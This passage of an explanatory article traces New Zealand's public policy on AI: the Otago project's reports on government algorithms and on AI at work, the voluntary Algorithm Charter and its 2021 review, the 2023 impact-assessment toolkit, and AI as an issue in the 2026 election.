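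The Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* collected reactions to the report from three outside academics in May 2019. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, welcomed it and warned that bias and systemic racism could grow without robust regulation. Benjamin Liu, who taught commercial law at the University of Auckland, was more cautious about new rules and wanted them "when the need arises". Liu also stressed the benefits of AI, citing police in New Delhi who had used facial recognition to find 3,000 missing children in four days.

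David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought the report understated the risks. He wanted a regulator like a medicines agency, which would require independent studies showing that an algorithm worked and could stop its use if the outcomes were bad. The eight steps are weak on this point because the agency that wants the tool supplies the accuracy rating. Under those steps, the regulator could ask for more evidence, but it would start from the agency's figures.

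### The government chooses a voluntary charter

Officials were already working on a different response. Stats NZ's *Report to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) says that in June 2019, following the October 2018 stocktake of government algorithms, they advised ministers to adopt a voluntary charter and provide training for government analysts. Some agencies thought a charter was too little, while others feared it would stifle innovation.

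The public consultation drew 34 submissions. Data.govt.nz's *Consultation and submissions summary* records that the University of Otago asked for a new regulatory body that would review agencies' evaluations, keep a register and report each year. Ten submitters wanted a group to advise on or oversee the charter, though they differed on what it should do. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, thought a charter was "highly likely to fail" and called for regulation with a means of redress.

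Stats NZ advised against a new body. In New Zealand, each agency's chief executive answers for its decisions, and most of the algorithms in the stocktake supported services that an agency was already responsible for. Anyone with a complaint could go to the Ombudsman or the Privacy Commissioner. This reasonably explains who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it doesn't answer the Otago team's main objection, which is that a complaints system depends on people noticing that an algorithm has wronged them.

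The draft charter of February 2020 would have covered all new algorithms immediately and existing ones after five years. Stats NZ also proposed to publish a quarterly list of new algorithms. The final text, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), included neither proposal. Twenty-one agencies had signed it when it appeared in July.

Signatories rate each algorithm on a matrix, by how likely an unintended harm is and how serious it would be. If the rating is low, they "could" apply the Charter; if moderate, they "should"; if high, they "must". They make six commitments:

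- to explain how algorithms inform decisions
- to embed a Māori perspective, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi
- to consult the people affected
- to understand the limits of their data and manage bias
- to have algorithms regularly peer reviewed
- to retain human oversight

For human oversight, the Charter requires agencies to name a contact person, provide a way to challenge decisions and explain what part people play in them. It does not require a person to make the final decision, so it avoids the kind of regulatory placebo that the Otago team had warned about, whether or not its drafters had that warning in mind.

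| | Otago proposal, 2019 | Algorithm Charter, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Predictive algorithms, including new uses of old ones | Any algorithm, with priority for the riskiest |
| Agencies | Government agencies generally | Only those that sign |
| Who judges the risk | The agency, then the regulator | The agency |
| If the risk is high | The regulator can question, set conditions or refuse | The agency must apply the six commitments |
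| Public register | Yes, with an annual report | No |
| Enforcement | The regulator can withhold permission | None |

The Charter is broader in one respect because it doesn't define "algorithm", on the grounds that a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one, so it could cover a checklist like the YORST. But the police did not sign until later. Data.govt.nz now lists 29 signatories, including the business ministry, which is responsible for Immigration New Zealand.

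### Did the report influence the Charter?

The Charter's drafters cited the Otago report twice, once as a good discussion of types of predictive algorithm and once in a list of related work. At the launch, however, the New Zealand Government traced the Charter to the officials' 2018 report and did not mention Otago, and the briefing to the minister did the same. Officials recommended the Charter only a month after the Otago report came out, so the report may have encouraged them, but the documents do not show that it did. According to the documents, the government considered a regulator and rejected it.

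Gavaghan found "plenty to like" in the Charter and thought other governments could use it as a blueprint, according to Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards* (2020). But he said everything depended on implementation, and he still wanted an oversight body covering all of government.

A year later, Gavaghan told a committee of the UK Parliament in *Written evidence (NTL0047)* that stocktakes like New Zealand's quickly go out of date and that a register would solve this if it were maintained. Gavaghan also saw promise in combining an agency's own evaluation with referral to independent experts. This is close to the 2019 proposal, except that experts who only advise cannot refuse permission.

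### What the 2021 review found

The consultancy Taylor Fry examined the Charter's first year in the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), published by data.govt.nz. Almost all agencies and experts supported the Charter, and it had changed some practices. The Ministry of Justice had published a list of its algorithms with their risk ratings, and the police had commissioned a stocktake. Some agencies had chosen simpler models over more accurate ones so that staff could oversee them better.

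Most agencies had done no more than list their algorithms and rate the risks. Few had begun the harder work of measuring bias, and many were unsure what would count as compliance. There was no formal monitoring and no penalty for breaking a commitment. Some interviewees thought the risk matrix was too easy to "game", because agencies rate themselves. When agencies shared case studies, some thought a colleague elsewhere had underestimated the risk of an important algorithm. The Otago team had wanted a regulator to settle disagreements of this kind.

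The reviewers could not recommend making the Charter compulsory, because Stats NZ had excluded its voluntary status from the review. They suggested that the government develop a public register and consider an oversight body, which they scored four out of five for importance but only one for ease. The project had some influence on the review, as Gavaghan was among the experts interviewed, and the review cites research on "the control problem" as a reason not to rely on human oversight alone.

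The government's next plan was more modest. As a member of the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments publish commitments to openness, New Zealand promised a network for sharing good practice, a plan for the review's main suggestions, and better guidance. The partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use (NZ0031)* rated the commitment's ambition low and its early results moderate.

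### The impact assessment toolkit

The main product was a toolkit for algorithm impact assessments, which Stats NZ released in December 2023. It replaced the risk matrix with a short set of screening questions. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* tells agencies to complete a full questionnaire if an algorithm is likely to have a "material impact", or if they are unsure whether it will. A material impact means that the algorithm could harm people's rights, opportunities or access to important services.

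Whether a tool needs a full assessment can depend on how an agency uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no full assessment if archivists use it on old documents. It may need one if an agency uses it to read application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting and cause them to miss out on a service. The same reasoning would apply to the YORST, although under the guide agencies are meant to screen a "new or different algorithm" at the planning stage, and it is not clear that they must do so when only the purpose changes.

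Knott and Liddicoat gave Stats NZ feedback on the toolkit, which closely resembles the first three of the Otago team's eight steps. At the team's fourth step, the agency's report would have gone to a regulator, but under the toolkit it goes to decision-makers in the same agency. Agencies can also choose how much of the toolkit to use.

### The position in March 2026

*Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Johniel Bocacao worked at ACC and based the paper on a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington. The paper sorts the review's practical suggestions into seven groups. The government had completed two, the toolkit and the network for sharing practice. Two more had advanced, mainly through work outside the agencies in charge of the Charter. There was no public evidence of progress on the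 other three: the register, the oversight body and new ways to involve citizens.

No agency had published a completed impact assessment in the two years the toolkit had existed. The paper's researchers searched signatories' websites in December 2025 and found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, from the Ministry of Justice. The Government Chief Digital Officer had promised a central AI register by 2027 and had appointed an expert panel on AI, but the panel had no power to oversee agencies. Bocacao and colleagues credited the 2019 report with recommending a government-wide register.

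Canada has done more from a similar starting point. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal agencies develop or buy after 1 April 2020. It sorts them into four levels by their effects, from brief and reversible to permanent. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement. Agencies must publish their impact assessments. The government has reviewed the directive four times.

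Bocacao and colleagues saw advantages in both countries' approaches. New Zealand's Charter asks agencies to consult affected communities and include a Māori perspective whenever it applies, while Canada's directive has no equivalent duty to indigenous peoples. But agencies find Canada's requirements easier to follow because they are more specific. New Zealand could copy Canada's public register cheaply, since the two countries' open data websites use the same software.

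The comparison partly weakens the case for the Otago proposal, because Canada obtained published assessments by giving its agencies a binding instruction, without creating a regulator. However, publication only lets outsiders look for mistakes. Canada does not require independent approval before an agency uses a risky system, which the Otago team's sixth step was meant to provide.

Bocacao and colleagues thought that existing law was adequate for government AI. They relied mainly on the right to reasons under the Official Information Act, and argued that an approximate explanation constructed after a decision would not satisfy it. This reading would prevent an agency from using an unexplainable system to make final decisions about people. It would also count against the explanation systems that Knott and the rest of the Otago team recommended in 2019.

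According to the paper, agencies needed one clear manual in place of many overlapping guides. It would resemble the government's information security manual, which lets agencies depart from some recommendations if they document and accept the remaining risk. A manual would help staff who don't know what compliance means, but it may not change the behaviour of agencies that already have a detailed toolkit and publish nothing, a failure that the paper itself links to the lack of enforcement. The right to reasons also protects only people who know to ask for them, a weakness that the 2019 report identified.

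### AI policy and the 2026 election

By then the debate extended well beyond government algorithms. The National-led coalition's July 2025 strategy took a "light-touch and principles-based" approach to AI, and New Zealand still had no AI-specific law. In September 2025 Andrew Lensen, a co-author of the March 2026 paper, joined other experts in calling on Parliament to regulate AI. His call is compatible with the paper, which defends existing law only for government systems and accepts the case for regulating wider harms.

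The opposition Labour Party took up the issue a year later. The party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), released on 9 September, promised an Office of AI to coordinate work across government, with a senior minister accountable for it. Labour also promised standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect lives, and accused National of pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs. The plan included a regulator, but it would cover online safety, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026).

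Labour's office would differ from the one the Otago team had wanted. Labour described it as a coordinator and did not mention any power to examine an agency's algorithm or refuse permission to use it. Labour's proposal still went further than some parties were willing to go. News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026) compared the commitments of six parties as advance voting opened on 26 October. The parties agreed that new data centres should supply their own electricity, but went into the final vote on 7 November divided over whether the country needed an AI office or regulator.

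## The 2021 report on work and the members' later careers

The project's second report, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* (2021), shifted the focus from government to the workplace. Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin asked how the country could prepare without knowing how many jobs AI would destroy, a number they declined to estimate. They also asked what the law should do about the software that employers were already using to hire and manage people.

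### Why the team gave no figure for job losses

In the best-known forecast, from 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne examined 702 occupations and found that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Other researchers later put the share of jobs affected at 14 per cent or even 5 per cent. Gavaghan and colleagues thought much of the disagreement came from method. Frey and Osborne treated a whole job as at risk if machines could take over part of it. But banks still employ clerks, even though the work barely resembles what clerks did in 1980. An OECD study of separate tasks found that machines could fully take over only 9 per cent of American jobs.

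The team doubted that better methods would settle the matter, because nobody had good data on what most jobs involve and nobody could foresee the jobs AI would create. It compared AI to electricity. Early factory owners replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor but kept their machines crowded around the same drive shaft. The large gains came only when they built new factories around electric power, and for more than a decade the change held the economy back. The team likewise expected AI to bring costs first and most of its benefits later.

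The report's one forecast was that mass unemployment was unlikely. The reason given was that being out of work harms people's finances and wellbeing so much that most will accept even poor and insecure work instead. This argument is incomplete, because employers must also want to hire those people at a legal wage. Unemployment was very high in the 1930s, even though it was at least as painful then.

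New Zealand's experience has not contradicted the forecast so far. Unemployment was 5.3 per cent in the September 2025 quarter, which is high by recent standards but not mass unemployment, and the figure does not separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy. Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand firms race to adopt AI, but policies lag* that as many as 87 per cent of workplaces used AI, according to MyHR, a company that advises small and medium-sized employers. That figure does not show whether anyone lost a job to AI.

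A low unemployment rate would not show that workers were doing well either. If the team was right about why people stay in work, the damage would appear in their pay, hours and job security. Testing this would require following displaced workers into their next jobs.

### Three futures

Instead of a forecast, the team described three scenarios and asked government to prepare for all of them, since it expected some mixture.

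| Scenario | What happens to workers | Who gains most | Main policies discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | They become more productive, and most move into better jobs | New Zealand workers | Shorter hours, if people would rather have time than money |
| Replacing onshore | AI pushes many into worse-paid work | New Zealand companies | Heavier taxes, perhaps including a wealth tax, and redistribution |
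| Replacing offshore | AI pushes many into worse-paid work | Foreign companies | Public investment in those companies, and support for local competitors |

The third scenario is the hardest for a small country because the largest AI companies employ few New Zealanders and pay little tax in New Zealand. The state can own shares in these companies even if it cannot tax their profits, so the team wanted to enlarge New Zealand's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to buy more of those shares. The team preferred this to encouraging people to invest for themselves, which would leave the poorest with the least. Wealthier people pay more of the tax that goes into a public fund, but everyone has an equal claim on its earnings.

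The idea is a form of insurance, since the shares should do well in a future where New Zealand workers do badly. But the insurance is expensive. The New Zealand Superannuation Fund, which the team took as its model, held $47 billion and had earned an average of 9.6 per cent a year. That is about $4.5 billion a year, or about $900 for each of the country's five million people, and the fund is already meant to help pay for pensions. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, so a fund that buys after everyone has noticed AI will profit only if the companies do better than expected.

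The team also suggested that government could back local AI companies, especially in social media, just as it had set up Kiwibank to compete with Australian-owned banks. This proposal is weaker because few people want a social network that their friends don't use, whereas a customer can switch banks alone. The team had also explained in the report that the large platforms would be very difficult to compete against because of their stores of data.

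A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might help in any of the three futures. People could take part-time work without losing a benefit, and nobody would face the stigma of claiming one. The team had "no doubt" that a well-designed scheme would improve wellbeing, but it thought that the cost was too high and political agreement too unlikely after the pandemic.

### The shorter working week

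The team's preferred policy was to shorten the working week as AI spread. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technical progress would let his grandchildren's generation work 15 hours a week. Living standards rose even faster than he expected, but working hours did not fall to match. New Zealanders worked an average of 1,779 hours a year, compared with 1,363 in Germany, and 15 per cent of New Zealanders worked more than 50 hours a week.

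In the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021), Maclaurin argued that a shorter week was feasible because office workers can often get as much done in four days as in five. The report relied on company trials. A New Zealand financial firm found no loss of productivity, which it said was because office staff waste a good deal of time and waste less when they are happier. Microsoft reported a 40 per cent productivity gain in Japan. These results are encouraging, but the employers chose to take part and judged their own success.

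That explanation does not apply to bus drivers, who cannot drive five days' worth of routes in four. Gavaghan and colleagues recognised that shorter hours would directly cut output in such "operational" jobs, which they said included nursing. A hospital ward that needs 1,000 hours of nursing a week can manage with 25 nurses working 40 hours each, but needs just over 31 if they work 32 hours. If they all keep their full pay, the wage bill rises by a quarter.

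The team proposed that government should subsidise the difference, so that office workers would not be the only ones to benefit. It pointed to Germany's *Kurzarbeit* ("short work") scheme, in which the state pays people 60 per cent of the income they lose when their hours fall. A nurse who went from five days to four under those terms would receive 92 per cent of the old wage. Maclaurin wanted such workers to keep their full wage, which would cost more. The team argued that the subsidy would still be far cheaper than a basic income and that less overwork would reduce health spending, but it did not estimate the cost of the subsidy or the health savings.

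The report also presented the shorter week as a way to share out good jobs if AI made them scarce. This conflicts with the evidence from offices. If staff produce as much in four days as in five, they gain leisure, but their employer has no reason to hire anyone else. The hospital would need six more trained nurses to maintain its output, so the change would create jobs there if it could find the nurses. The policy will therefore rarely be cheap and create jobs in the same workplace. The case for it is stronger as a remedy for overwork.

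### Getting hired

A woman looking for a technical job may never see the vacancy, because websites show each advertisement only to some users. The report cited an experiment with simulated users in which Google showed advertisements for coaching towards executive jobs paying over $200,000. It showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible for the difference.

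The Human Rights Act, including its rule on indirect discrimination, also covers job advertising. Gavaghan and colleagues thought it probably applied to ad targeting too, but no case had tested this, and people cannot complain about advertisements they never saw. They wanted official guidance on whether the Act covers targeting. They also wanted rules, like those the European Union was then considering, that would make platforms disclose how they choose an advertisement's audience.

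If she does apply, software may sort her CV. Amazon trained such a tool on past applications, most of which came from men, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". People are not reliably better, though. The report described a study of low-skilled jobs in which managers who overrode a tool's recommendations made worse hires than they would have by following them.

The team proposed comparing the rates at which hiring software selects people from different groups. If 200 men and 100 women apply and the software shortlists 40 men and 10 women, it has chosen one man in five but only one woman in ten. The employer can then see where to look for discrimination, though the gap doesn't prove it. The report recommended that government consider requiring makers of hiring tools to build in this comparison, so that employers could run a bias audit on each round of recruitment.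 The employer would do the audit because bias usually comes from the data used to train a tool for a particular company.

This proposal is practical but incomplete, because it would require manufacturers to make audits possible without requiring employers to carry them out. It would also help small firms less, since a company that interviews a dozen people a year will see large differences between groups by chance alone.

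At the interview, software may analyse an applicant's voice or face. One study found that such software attributed more negative emotions to black men's faces than to white men's, even when the men were smiling. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, wanted to ban the use of these tools in important decisions. The Otago team instead asked for more varied training data and published measures of accuracy. Those changes would help if the software had been trained on too few faces of some kinds, but not if facial expressions are poor predictors of how well someone will do the job. The team was more sceptical of an Illinois law that requires employers to get an applicant's consent before using AI to analyse a video interview, because someone who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

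### Being managed and watched

Once she has the job, software may set her shifts and tasks. This can help workers, who may get earlier notice of their shifts and find them easier to swap. But the report also described extreme uses, such as Amazon warehouses where a device on the worker's arm vibrates to guide the arm's movements and sets a time limit of seconds for finding each item. Uber, the ride-hailing company, cuts off drivers whose average customer rating falls too low, without a manager first asking for their side of the story. The team repeated its 2019 warning that having a human manager simply approve the software's recommendations would not solve this.

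New Zealand's Employment Relations Act requires an employer considering dismissal to act fairly, disclose the relevant information and let the employee respond to it. In *Gilbert v Transfield Services* (2013), a company chose whom to make redundant partly by using a psychometric test bought from another firm. The company could not explain the test to Gilbert and apparently did not understand it. The Employment Court held the dismissal unjustified, in part because nobody can comment meaningfully on a score whose basis is secret.

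The same reasoning would seem to apply to an algorithm that an employer cannot explain, so employers have a strong reason to avoid using one when dismissing staff. It has much less effect on everyday decisions, such as who gets the Saturday shift. Gavaghan and colleagues recommended that employers consider making task allocation "explainable", so that workers could ask why they got a particular job or shift and receive a meaningful answer. The Act protects employees, but companies like Uber have treated their drivers as contractors.

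Surveillance often begins with a harmless purpose. The report retold the experience of "Ingrid", who worked in a British warehouse where managers introduced a hand-worn scanner and told staff it would help identify mistakes. The scanner also recorded how fast each person worked and how long they spent on breaks, and within months managers were using the data to help decide whom to dismiss.

New Zealand's Privacy Act generally forbids using personal information for a new purpose, with exceptions, such as when the person has authorised the new use. Paul Roth, an Otago law professor, doubted that the Act would help much, since in the few reported cases the Privacy Commissioner had allowed workplace surveillance, some of it covert. The employment courts had been somewhat more protective. In 2006 the Employment Court ruled against a company that had not properly consulted its staff before installing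 a fingerprint scanner to record working hours. Staff said the scanner made them feel like criminals.

The team asked the Privacy Commissioner to consider a code of practice on workplace surveillance. It also wanted WorkSafe, the safety regulator, to consider its own surveillance code, because constant monitoring can harm mental health. A second WorkSafe code would cover robots that work beside people, since existing guidance assumed employers could fence robots off.

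### Chatbots and their customers

The last part of the report dealt with the people whom workers serve. In 2018 a BBC journalist posing as a 12-year-old told Woebot, a mental health chatbot, about being forced to have sex. Its replies included praise for how much the child cared about "connection". A chatbot could transfer such conversations to a person, but the team pointed out that some people choose a chatbot because it is not a person. For example, many Māori who cannot speak the Māori language feel embarrassed about it, and practising with a machine can help. An unexpected transfer could drive such users away, so companies should tell people in advance when a transfer will happen and what information will go with it.

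The team also thought that New Zealand should seriously consider requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, at least in expensive sales and political campaigns. California already had such a law. The rule would be much easier to write than one on bias or transparency. However, the team accepted that people can become attached to a machine and let it persuade them even when they know what it is.

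This part of the report has dated most. The chatbots it described mainly followed scripts and handled open-ended conversation poorly, so the team expected the most predictable conversations to be the easiest to automate. ChatGPT and Claude, which Mitchell listed among the tools in use at New Zealand workplaces in 2026, do not depend on scripts. Disclosure is therefore more important, because customers can no longer identify a chatbot by its failure to follow a conversation.

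### What became of the recommendations

The University of Otago's repository has recorded 415 views or downloads of the report, though readers could also get it elsewhere. In *How will artificial intelligence change the way we work?* (2021), Gavaghan presented the report's argument to a wider audience, focusing on hiring and surveillance rather than the shorter working week.

New Zealand has not introduced a subsidised short week, and it has no AI-specific law requiring chatbots to identify themselves or hiring tools to support bias audits. The closest match to the team's suggestions is the Privacy Commissioner's 2025 code on biometrics, the automated analysis of faces, fingerprints and similar traits. The code applies to employers and restricts the use of such data to infer emotions, but it is much narrower than the workplace surveillance code the team had suggested.

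The team also wanted private employers to assess an algorithm's effects on privacy, equality and wellbeing before using it. Government agencies received a toolkit for this in 2023, but most companies seem to be at an earlier stage. According to Mitchell, only 5.7 per cent of the businesses that MyHR tracks had any AI policy in November 2026, and only 2.3 per cent of those with five or fewer employees did. MyHR sells advice on such matters, and some of its clients are in Australia and Canada. A policy on using ChatGPT is not an impact assessment, but a firm without even a basic policy is unlikely to have carried one out.

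### *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*

The project also produced a book for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (Zerilli, Danaher and colleagues, 2021), which MIT Press published in February 2021. The 2019 report's five authors wrote it with John Danaher and Merel Noorman, who came from outside the project, and Zerilli was now lead author. The book covers many of the same topics as the two reports, including bias, transparency, human control and employment, but for readers in any country. The 2021 report drew on the book's chapters on fairness and on jobs.

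Reimer (2021), reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, called its explanations exemplary in clarity and thought it should be widely read. Another reviewer found it a useful overview but thought its authors were better at explaining problems than at reaching logical conclusions about them. That criticism also applies to some extent to the 2021 report, which often recommends that somebody should "consider" a measure. MIT Press published a paperback of the book in December 2025.

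### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy

Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy existed alongside the project for about three years and continued after the project's funding and reports had ended. RNZ's *The era of artificial intelligence in New Zealand* (2018) reported the centre's launch that June, almost a year before the project's first report. Gavaghan and Maclaurin were the centre's first co-directors. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Chance to lead ethical use of AI*, Gavaghan expected it to draw together Otago's existing research on AI, including the project.

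The centre studies AI policy in New Zealand and abroad, and tries to build links with government and industry. According to the podcast DX Talks, Maclaurin also signed an agreement between the university and the Department of Internal Affairs on research into AI's social, ethical and legal effects. In July 2026 the university's website still named Maclaurin as the centre's director, which suggests that the centre still exists but gives little indication of how much research it does.

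### Knott's international work and the other members

Knott took up the problem of foreign technology companies, which the project had set aside in 2017 as too hard for New Zealand to tackle alone. He worked through the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that brings governments and outside experts together. He began with recommender systems, the software that decides which posts each social media user sees. In a November 2021 report for the partnership, he and ten colleagues proposed a "collaborative method" for studying how these systems affect their users. In a companion report, two legal researchers examined how the method could apply to terrorist and violent extremist material.

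Collaboration matters because outsiders have difficulty telling whether a system led someone to watch more and more extreme videos or simply followed their tastes. A company can find out by giving two similar groups of users different versions of the system and comparing what they go on to watch, but outside researchers cannot run that test without the company's help. A further report on recommender systems followed in November 2022.

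The same group then proposed regulating generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *AI and Society Research Group*. A company would have to provide a reliable way of detecting its model's output before releasing the model to the public. This extends the 2021 report's idea about chatbots from conversations to anything a machine writes. The duty would fall on the developer because it can build a hidden statistical pattern into the text, whereas a teacher or editor can only guess from the style. But heavy rewriting can remove the pattern, and the rule would be hard to enforce once anyone can download and alter a model.

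The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. This is close to what Knott's group wanted, but others were calling for similar measures at the time, so the group may not have influenced the law.

By then Knott had moved to Victoria University of Wellington, where he co-wrote the March 2026 paper on the Algorithm Charter. He also served on an AI advisory panel convened by the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor. Maclaurin stayed at Otago. Gavaghan moved to the University of Bristol and Zerilli to the University of Edinburgh, and both continued to work on law and technology.
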